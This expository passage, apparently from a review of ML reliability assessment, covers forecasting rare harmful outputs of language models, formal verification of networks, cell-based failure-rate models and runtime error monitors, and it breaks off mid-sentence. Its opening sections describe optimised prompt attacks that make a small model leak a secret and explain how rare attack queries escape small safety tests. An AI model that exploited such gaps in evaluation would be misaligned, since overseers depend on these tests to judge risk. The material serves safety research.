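Angell and colleagues found that small changes to a request's wording, made without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that the estimate for one request is a poor guide to behavior in deployment, but report that estimates for a set of requests can be used to forecast average and worst-case harm on new ones.

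### A rare kind of input that the test missed

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically why these forecasts go wrong. Part of the error is random noise from having only a few high scores. With the usual way of fitting the line to ten scores, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which is consistent with the finding that only 34% were too low. Another part arises when the true relationship is curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low depending on the direction of the curve.

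The most dangerous error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test missed. In the example, suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusual trick and scores 0.5, which means it succeeds 55% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such query, but 100,000 deployment queries will contain about 20. If the test misses them, the company would forecast a worst-case success rate of 19% when the real one is at least 55%, and its ten highest scores would not reveal the mistake.

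A forecast from a small test can miss rare failures even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A larger test would help only if it were large enough to include the unusual queries that cause these failures. If the scores of ordinary queries contain no information about the unusual ones, fitting a better line to those scores would not help.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts, using messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations that its creators had marked as toxic. The score measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which varied widely in size. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the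 test set.

Jones and colleagues may have underestimated less often because one model wrote all the queries on each topic, which probably made the queries more alike than messages from thousands of people. A company that tests with generated queries should therefore be wary of expecting the reported accuracy with real users. The results from eleven models are also weaker evidence than they may seem, since the models belong to two families and the test used one collection of prompts and one kind of failure.

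### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far its predictions are from the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error.

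A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell sharply, but the highest probability that the model would leak a secret rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The safeguard blocked any training signal that would have raised a risk score.

The safeguarded method was tested in two artificial settings. In one, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with this method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not seen in training. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, cut it less than sixfold.

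In the other setting, a program had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The new method cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, but ordinary training, which aims only to improve the program's performance, cut it 15-fold. Adding a correction fitted to past forecast errors increased the reductions to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training. Because these errors are squared, a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller, and a 14-fold reduction makes it about four times smaller.

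The 60-fold figure also matters less for practical safety than it seems to. Training lowered the highest leak probability in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the improved forecast concerned leaks that would never happen in practice, and an operator would have little need to forecast them. Ordinary safety training lowered the probability by about as much.

A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible is closer to what an operator might need. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the password game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Earlier attempts on those prompts had broken the model's replies altogether.

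These experiments show that training can change how predictable a model's worst failures are, at least in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new grids, but only with the kinds of attack and trap they had trained on, so it is unknown whether the forecast would hold for kinds of input missing from the training data. They also had to score a training set as large as the deployment they wanted to forecast. A robotaxi company's training set would have to include the unusual arrangements of cones that its cars misread, and if the company had already collected those, it could test the cars on them directly.

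## What does formal verification say about future failures?

A test of 1,000 inputs can easily miss a kind of input that makes up one in 5,000. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including rare ones. For example, it might prove that a network's braking command never falls below a certain value for any distance to an obstacle from 10 to 50 metres and any speed from 5 to 20 metres per second.

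An engineer gives a verification tool a network, a set of inputs and a property to check over that set. The tool may prove that the property holds, find an input in the set that violates it (a counterexample), or run out of time before doing either.

### Bounds for a two-neuron network

Suppose a tiny network receives x, a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre (negative if the car is to the left). It outputs y, the amount by which the car should slow down, in metres per second:

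h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The two neurons, h₁ and h₂, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, as neurons in many real networks do. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. They cannot try every value of x, because there are infinitely many.

In bound propagation, the tool calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range for a proof. In reality y never reaches 2, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1 for the same x, but the separate ranges don't contain that information.

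The tool can therefore split the undecided region in two. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero, and if x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero. In both halves y is at most 1, so the property holds everywhere. If the limit had been 0.9, further splitting would have led the tool towards the ends of the range, where x = 0.95 is a counterexample.

A better way to calculate bounds makes the split unnecessary here. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these limits, x cancels out, so y is at most 1.

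Larger networks usually need both methods. Splitting is slow because each undecided neuron can either output zero or pass on its input, so 30 of them have up to a billion combinations. Good bounds let a tool settle many combinations at once.

### Networks for avoiding aircraft collisions

The field's best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories. The system uses the one with the lowest score. A property to verify might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

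In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that turns a neural network and a property into a set of mathematical constraints and searches for an input that violates the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks of ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, or six hours in all. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows users of the 2026 version of MATLAB, a commercial program, how to check these properties.

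When a team retrains a network, the old proof doesn't apply to the new version. The team can rerun the verification within hours, whereas rebuilding a record of failure-free driving might take years.

Seven tools took part in the 2025 VNN-COMP competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. These numbers are a poor guide to how often verification would succeed in industry, partly because the people who proposed the problems often removed the easy ones. VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026, so the figures may be out of date.

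Verification tools can have bugs, and a false proof could be dangerous. The competition organisers gave ten points for a correct result and took away 150 for an incorrect one. Under the main rules, the second-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had five results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had none. However, the organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance, so they could detect a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. They eventually want to require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

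The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. When they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one part in a million, NeuralSAT's count of incorrect results rose from five to 17. A network verified on a workstation could therefore slightly exceed its limit on a car's chip. An engineer can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the car needs.

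### Following a vehicle over several steps

When a network steers a vehicle, each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next one. *Reachability analysis* therefore starts with a set of possible positions and calculates every steering command the network could give from them. It then uses a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate the set of positions the vehicle could reach after one step, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the vehicle cannot hit one within the steps analysed, provided the motion model is right.

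To be safe, the tool makes each set slightly too large, and the excess can accumulate. Suppose a vehicle starts within 0.1 metres of its intended path, and the network halves the distance at every step. After ten steps, the vehicle is within about a tenth of a millimetre of the path. A tool that ignores how the correction depends on the position would combine an offset of up to 0.1 metres with a correction of up to 0.05 metres in the wrong direction, giving a bound of 0.15 metres after one step. The bound grows by half at every step and reaches 5.8 metres after ten, so the tool would report a possible collision with a wall two metres away, although the vehicle would never come near it.

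In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) analysed a learned controller that docks an underwater vehicle in a cage. They started from an existing tool, POLAR, which represents each quantity by a polynomial and a small error range to keep track of how position and correction are related. But its errors built up so quickly that it rated almost every set of starting positions as unsafe. The researchers reduced the errors by skipping the approximation for neurons that were certain to output zero or to pass on their input unchanged. This also cut the average computing time from 129 seconds to seven.

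They then analysed 500 starting states, using data from a water tank, and weighted the results by how often each kind of start occurs. The method rated the controller as less reliable than ordinary simulation did, because it counts a whole set of starting positions as unsafe if a collision is possible from any of them. The researchers attribute the controller's low reliability to its training, which rewarded fast docking but not safety. For safety, they ran the real vehicle only from starting positions they had verified, so the experiment could not test the predicted failure rate.

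### From a proven region to a failure rate

Formal verification can prove that a system cannot fail under certain conditions, or find a counterexample showing that it can. It does not show how often the system will encounter those conditions, which depends on the operational profile.

If a proof rules out failure throughout a set of inputs, then

P(failure) ≤ P(the input is outside the set)

If 99.9% of inputs in actual use fall inside the verified set, the failure probability is at most one in 1,000. To support a claim of one in a million, engineers would need to show that at most one input in a million falls outside the set. By the rule of three, that takes three million independent inputs from actual use, all inside the set. This is still easier than an ordinary test of three million inputs, because a program can check whether each input is in the set and nobody has to judge the network's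 answers.

For inputs outside the proven set, engineers also need to know how likely the network is to fail. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, propose dividing all possible inputs into small cells and adding up the risk:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, and λ is the overall probability of failure per input. This is the calculation used earlier for closed lanes, repeated for every kind of situation.

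The invented numbers below are for a car with only three cells.

| Situation | Share of use | Failure probability | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane | 90% | 1 in a million | 0.9 |
| Roadworks beside an open lane | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Gap in a row of cones across the lane | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 100 |

In total, the car fails about 111 times per million uses, and 90% of these failures happen in the rarest situation. A proof that it never fails in an open lane would cover 90% of its use but rule out less than 1% of its failures.

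Suppose that roadworks spread, and gaps in cones make up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, while the share of open lanes falls to 89.1%. The total failure rate rises about ninefold, to 1,011 per million uses, even though the network has not changed and every proof about it still holds.

The total is equally sensitive to mistakes in the profile. If engineers estimate the shares from 1,000 recorded situations, there is a 37% chance that no record contains a gap in the cones. They would then predict about 11 failures per million uses, a tenth of the true number.

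### How the cell model performed

To calculate a cell's failure probability, engineers need to know the correct label for its inputs. Zhao and colleagues make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate the necessary size from the shortest distance between two recorded examples with different labels. If a cell contains labelled examples, they apply that label to the whole cell, then draw random inputs from it and count the network's errors.

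A formal proof can replace some of this sampling. If a tool proves that the network is correct in 90% of a cell, the engineers can assume that it fails in the remaining 10%. This overestimates the risk as long as inputs are spread evenly across the cell, as the model assumes.

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on five datasets. The first came from a Siemens Mobility challenge in which a network has to classify points on a square.

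| Data | Error rate in an ordinary test | Failure probability from the cell model |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23% |

In the Siemens challenge, the failure probability would be 0.30% if every cell counted equally. Weighting each cell by how often its inputs occur in use raised it to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were common. For the digits and photographs, the estimates were higher than the ordinary error rates because the networks often misclassified slightly altered versions of the pictures. It is unclear how many such alterations would occur in use.

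The results for the points raise doubts about the method, because its estimate of the failure rate is ten times lower than that of an ordinary test, which is already unbiased if the test examples represent actual use. One likely cause is how the method treats cells without labelled examples, which are most common when data are sparse. It assumes that the network's most frequent answer in such a cell is correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest that people might label those regions.

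The margins of error don't reflect this problem. For the Siemens data, the published upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Applying the paper's formula to its published variance gives about 0.88%, which is still less than half the error rate in the ordinary test.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so nobody can check every cell for images. Zhao and colleagues compressed each photograph to 16 numbers and checked only the 23,000 most frequently used cells, which took about 43 hours of computing at 6.7 seconds per cell. This shortcut is dangerous because the unchecked cells may cause most of the failures, as the three-cell example shows. Engineers could calculate an upper limit on the failure probability by assuming that the network always fails in the unchecked cells, but if those cells make up 1% of use, the limit can't be lower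 than 1%.

The researchers intended the model to supply some of the initial confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires. But failure probabilities of around half a percent on artificial points don't come close to supporting a belief that a car is much safer than human drivers.

### Pedestrians, large networks and simplified surroundings

Engineers can write down what ACAS Xu must not do because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. They cannot do this for a pedestrian detector that uses camera images, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian, which is largely why the detector has to be learned. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a specification language with a term for "is a pedestrian". The term refers to whether a pedestrian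 is actually there, so it names the property but doesn't define which images a verification tool should check.

To verify an image classifier, researchers usually start with a labelled image and prove that small changes to it don't change the network's answer. That answer also has to be correct. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly stable but useless.

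The changes also have to be very small. One problem set in the 2025 competition concerns an indoor robot's camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A pedestrian taking one step changes the image far more. Even such proofs for a million labelled photographs would leave out nearly all the images a car will receive.

Proofs are harder for larger networks. Bensalem and colleagues estimated that one family of methods could handle only about 10,000 neurons, while modern networks had millions or billions. The 2025 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that network concerned changes to a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers, a more recent type of network, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, which is too few for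 a car maker to use them.

Verification can cover larger changes if engineers replace the camera with a model of what it records. Another problem set from the competition concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers connected it to a second network that generates camera images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values that vary the scene. A tool can then check the steering network on every image the generator can produce for a range of positions, without a definition of a taxiway in pixels. But the proof doesn't cover a wet taxiway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

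Models of motion have the same weakness. For one drone controller in the competition, researchers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof covers the drone's motion only as that network approximates it. In the underwater study, Dong and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs complete information about the vehicle and its surroundings. A runtime monitor can check some assumptions during operation, such as a maximum current or wind speed, but only those its sensors can measure.

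### Which guarantee is achievable?

Bensalem and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that a learning system will never fail, because its surroundings are too uncertain. Engineers can hope that a carefully written conventional program contains no faults, but failures of neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real task seems unlikely.

Bensalem and colleagues contrast two views of safety. On the "binary" view, engineers determine exactly where a system is safe and operate it only there. Bensalem and colleagues favour the "probabilistic" view, on which the boundary between safe and unsafe operation is too blurred for complex learning systems, so engineers should measure how likely failures are. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar position.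 It agrees with earlier researchers that proofs about extreme cases are neither necessary nor realistically achievable, because every practical application tolerates some risk.

The guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues hope for has the form

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where "error" is the probability that the system gives a wrong answer, ε is the highest acceptable value, and δ is the chance that the guarantee itself is wrong. They suggest grouping past inputs into boxes, calculating a limit on the error in each box, and estimating how often new inputs will fall into a known box. A monitor would reject inputs that resemble past mistakes. In 2023 they had not yet worked out how to combine the two calculations into one guarantee.

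A statistical guarantee of this kind still requires a lot of data. For ε of one in 1,000 and δ of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Bensalem and colleagues mention, requires about 1.5 million examples. The rule of three requires only 3,000 examples, all without an error, because it uses the fact that errors are rare.

The case for proofs is strongest when the acceptable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, as in aviation, because a proof does not become harder as that rate falls. For a small network whose inputs are a few measured quantities, it is realistic to treat correctness as all or nothing, at least for the properties that engineers can write down. The safety case still needs other evidence for the rest of the system. ACAS Xu's networks, for instance, could satisfy all ten properties and still give dangerous advice if the aircraft's sensors mismeasured the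 other aircraft's position.

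## Can a monitor recognise a wrong output?

A runtime monitor checks each output as the system produces it, whereas formal verification covers a whole set of inputs before deployment. The monitor can use the input, the output and the numbers that the network computes in between, but not the correct answer, so engineers have to find signals that tend to accompany mistakes. With a good enough signal, a hospital can send doubtful scans to a radiologist and let the program handle the rest.

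### Four signals

The most common signal is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier calculates a raw score z for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a car's software gives "open lane" a raw score of 4, "closed lane" 2 and "merging lane" 1. Softmax turns these into 84%, 11% and 4%. The monitor takes the highest, 84%, as the confidence and raises an alarm if it is below a chosen threshold.

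A model's confidence may not match how often it is right. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image classifier had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 images but got only 92.4% of them right. Engineers can rescale the confidence scores to correct this, but *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) points out that rescaling leaves the cases in the same order. A wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does, so no threshold can reject the wrong answer while keeping the right one.

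Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks put the probability of a closed lane at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.58. The average would be the same if all five gave 0.58, but the split suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Five networks need five times the computing of one. Dropout, a substitute that takes less computing to train, runs one network many times and switches off a random selection of its neurons each time.

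A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. The network converts each image into a list of internal numbers, called features, before it produces an answer. The monitor stores the features of the training images and calculates the distance from a new image's features to the nearest stored ones.

The European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper proposes checking whether the features the network relies on are present. The network can give a confident answer for a normal-looking image of a runway even when those features are missing.

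Finally, engineers can train a second model to predict the first one's errors. This requires examples of those errors, whereas the other signals need only the network and its training data.

### Abstaining on the doubtful cases

A system that abstains gives no answer when its confidence is below a set threshold. In a made-up example, a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 80 wrong. The hospital then ranks the scans by the program's confidence and lets it answer only the highest-ranked ones.

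| Scans answered | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 900 | 36 | 4% |
| 800 | 16 | 2% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% |

Holding back the 100 least confident answers removes 44 errors and 56 correct answers. Reducing the number of answers from 800 to 500 removes only 11 more errors and gives radiologists another 300 readings to do. The last five errors are among the program's most confident answers, where abstaining helps least.

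A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of cases answered. A perfect ranking would bring the error rate to zero at 92% coverage, and a random ranking would leave it at 8% throughout. Researchers often summarise the curve by its average height, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

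Researchers measure the ranking alone with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) notes that a score with an AUROC of 0.5 carries no information about errors. A score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUROC of 1.

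Abstaining helps more on some sets of images than on others. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) studied failures in which a model classified an image correctly until researchers altered it mildly. The 10% of images classified with the lowest confidence before the change contained 41% of these failures for one image source and 21% for another, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. Setting aside 20% of images raised the figures to 58% and 36%.

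### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors has focused on detecting unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a network is right about inputs that resemble its training data and wrong about others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) challenged this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their networks classified small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. It classified 93.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, and still classified 80.4% correctly after the researchers doubled the brightness.

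A detector that identifies bright photographs perfectly can still be a poor monitor of wrong outputs. Suppose this network receives 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 bright ones, and the detector flags every bright one and no others. It catches 1,960 errors but also rejects 8,040 correct answers. It misses all 630 errors on ordinary photographs, which are 24% of all errors. If only one photograph in ten were bright, it would miss 74% of the errors.

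Guérin and colleagues tested this idea more widely, in 54 scenarios. They combined two types of network and three collections of images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input: three sets of objects from new classes, three alterations such as blur, and three kinds of deliberate attack. They used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. For objects from new classes, every alarm was justified, because the network had no correct answer to choose. But in most of these scenarios the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar inputs. It missed more when the unfamiliar inputs were altered images or attacks.

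They also compared six real monitors. The one that caught the most errors did not stand out in the same way in the usual tests, which measure how well a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. A company that relied on those tests could therefore buy the wrong monitor.

Mistakes on familiar inputs are often simple confusions. The *ShiftGuard* classifier's most common errors were labelling 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, although the images had not changed since training. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to aircraft that land by camera, and recommends judging monitors by whether they predict the deployed model's errors.

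### Plain confidence is hard to beat

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared signals from four research communities that had mostly tested their methods separately. They tested the signals on ordinary test images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, subgroups missing from the training data, and new classes. The images included wildlife camera photos and images of biomedical samples.

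No method from the literature beat plain confidence across this range. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did best only when the new images were unrelated to the task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals. They lost their advantage when the new classes were closer to the known ones.

Dropout gave mixed results. With an older type of network, averaging the confidence over 50 dropout runs did better than plain confidence on all six ordinary test sets. Measuring how much the runs disagreed did worse than this average on all six, so disagreement itself added little. With a newer type of network, dropout did much worse than plain confidence on biomedical images from subgroups missing from the training data, with an average error rate among answered cases of 30% compared with 6%.

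Using plain confidence to decide when to abstain did not make the classifiers safe either. On the same biomedical task, the older network's average error rate among the cases it answered was 1% on ordinary test images and 14% on the missing subgroups. Part of the increase arose because the classifier made more mistakes on those subgroups, which abstaining could only partly offset.

Jaeger and colleagues also found an easily overlooked rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high confidences can all round to exactly 1 and can then no longer be ranked. In one case, this lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.86. Storing the numbers more precisely fixed the problem without changing the network.

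Studies from autumn 2026 still find plain confidence hard to beat. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared 20 scores on five networks under 385 combinations of network and changed images. On one network, plain confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854, while a well-known distance score had 0.494, slightly worse than chance. They argue that confidence already reflects the features that separate classes, so a distance score that relies on those features mostly repeats the same information.

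Shin and Kim therefore measure distance only in the remaining features and combine it with confidence. This did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of the 385 combinations, but the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on that network and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the one where confidence worked worst. They were testing their own method, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect an input that looks typical of the wrong class. In *ShiftGuard*, which used only unaltered images, adding a distance signal made error detection worse.

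A monitor could also alter the input slightly and check whether the model's answer changes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports 201 evaluations of this check, using six mild changes such as a small rotation or blur. On unaltered data, the check detected errors less well than the model's confidence did in every family of models, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

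They also proved part of the reason. A change can flip the answer only if

margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw scores

where the margin is the gap between the two highest raw scores. In the example of the lane, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2. Lowering the first score by 1 and raising the second by 1 produces a tie, and the size of that change is √(1² + 1²), or √2, exactly the minimum. Answers that flip easily therefore tend to have small margins, which already show up as low confidence.

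The check is more useful when something has corrupted the confidence itself. When Kalita and Singh attacked images with tiny changes designed to fool the network, the check separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of only 0.37, because the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. The check also helped with some kinds of image noise, but not with other kinds of change. For medical images, Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark in which no single score was best in all settings, so a hospital cannot simply adopt the score that did best on photographs.

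### Training a second model on the errors

Lahoti and colleagues train a group of decision-tree models to predict a classifier's errors. Each training example is an input labelled with whether the classifier got it wrong. The method can be added to any classifier, even one whose internal workings are secret.

The main difficulty in training a second model to recognise a network's errors is that there are few errors to learn from. One network in Guérin and colleagues' study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Errors are more common on new data, but someone has to label that data correctly to find them.

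Lahoti and colleagues also divide the risk into three sources with different remedies. The system should abstain if the classes overlap, and engineers should collect more data if the training data have gaps or replace the model if it is too simple. This breakdown would be more useful than a single score, but in their image tests Jaeger and colleagues could not clearly separate overlapping classes from gaps in the data. Measures intended for one source did not consistently work better where that source should have dominated.

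*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents an error predictor for an object detector that has to find every person in an image. Confidence is a poor signal here because when the detector misses a person, it produces no detection of that person and therefore no confidence score.

Their monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two small networks convert both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor calculates the angle between the lists. The researchers trained it on labelled photographs so that the angle would be small when the detector found everyone and large when it missed anyone. The monitor raises an alarm when the angle exceeds a threshold, which they set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

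Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5%, so the share of people missed fell by more than half. When three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were used instead, the detector found about 65%, hardly better than when photographs were rejected at random. The comparison favours the new monitor because it learned from labelled failures and those three methods did not. With a monitor trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features, the detector found 69.1%, which suggests that combining the two networks also helped.

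The 84.5% figure leaves out everyone in the rejected photographs, and a car would need a fallback for them. The monitor also has to run a second large network, which may take too long for use in a car.

The results were much worse on unfamiliar kinds of image. On average over cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found 29.1% of the people in all images and 34.2% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of image too, which contradicts these results. In bad weather, which matters most for driving, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor therefore still gave some information, but the detector missed more than a quarter of the people in the accepted images.

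### Predicting errors from the question

A language model's answer may contain hundreds of words, each with its own probability, and a low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to phrase the same fact. A monitor can judge the question instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses language models to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, following written rubrics. A separate predictor learns from past results how each kind of demand affects the chance of success.

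One simple form of predictor is logistic regression. With two scales and invented numbers, it might be

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 6 − knowledge − reasoning

A question that rates 2 for knowledge and 1 for reasoning gives s = 3 and a 95% chance of success. One that rates 4 on both gives s = −2 and a 12% chance. An operator could send the second question to a person without waiting for the model's answer.

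Such a predictor gives the same probability to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it cannot catch a wrong answer to an easy question. This limits its use as a monitor, because Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had earlier found no level of difficulty low enough for users to stop checking. The predictor also depends on graded results from the model it monitors, which an operator must collect again after an update.

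### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a system fails in one of 10,000 cases, and a monitor detects 95% of the failures but also flags 1% of correct outputs. In a million cases, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 failures and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be true. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten or eleven days.

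The monitor can still be well worth having. With failure probability p, loss L, precaution cost c, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the expected cost per case is

c × [pd + (1 − p)f] + pL × (1 − d)

If a failure costs $1,000,000 and a precaution $50, as in the earlier cost model, precautions taken after alarms cost about $0.50 per case and missed failures cost $5.00. The total is $5.50 per case, compared with $50 for taking the precaution every time and half a cent with a perfect warning. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of failure is above the earlier break-even point of one in 20,000. It is therefore worth taking after an alarm, when the chance is about one in 106, but not without an alarm, when the chance is about one in 198,000.

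Since missed failures account for most of the losses, the operator should accept more false alarms if that catches more failures. The table shows this case and three less favourable ones.

| Monitor | Failures acted on | False alarm rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 1% | $5.50 |
| More sensitive | 99% | 5% | $3.50 |
| AUROC of 0.85, strict threshold | 20% | 1% | $81 |
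| AUROC of 0.85, cheapest threshold | 89% | 40% | $31 |
| Original example, staff ignore half the alarms | 47.5% | 1% | $53 |

The original monitor would have an AUROC of at least 0.94, higher than the averages of about 0.83 to 0.85 for plain confidence on changed images in Shin and Kim's main results. The two rows for an AUROC of 0.85 assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At a 1% false alarm rate, a monitor with this AUROC misses four out of five failures. The cheapest option is then to take the precaution in 40% of all cases, which is still better than taking it every time but saves much less than in the original example.

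The last row shows why the share of alarms that are true matters even though it does not appear in the formula. People who see about a hundred false alarms for every true one may stop responding. If they ignore half of all alarms, the monitor costs more than constant precaution.

False alarms do less harm if the fallback is automatic, reliable and uses few resources. Researchers at LLNL, a US national laboratory, are starting to use a failure detector called PAGER in physics simulations where a learned model replaces part of the calculation. If PAGER flags a failure, the simulation runs the original physics code for that step. A false alarm then wastes some computing time, but nobody has to respond to it.

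The detection rate is also hard to measure when failures are rare. An operator with a million labelled cases would have only 100 failures to test the monitor on. If it caught 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 89% to 98%, and the cost per case could be from about $2 to $12.

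## Can a monitor warn early enough to act?

When a car is heading for a closed lane, an alarm helps only if enough time remains to respond, because the car keeps moving while its monitor computes a score. A hospital, by contrast, can hold back a doubtful scan until a radiologist has time to read it.

### The time budget

Between the first sign of trouble and the failure, the monitor has to recognise the sign, control has to pass to the fallback, and the fallback has to bring the system to safety. The time budget is therefore

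detection delay + switching time + manoeuvre time < time from the first sign to the failure

The lead time starts at the alarm, after the detection delay, so it has to cover only the switching and manoeuvre times. Each extra second of detection delay shortens the lead time by a second.

For a moving machine, distance is often easier to check than time. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the distance needed to stop as

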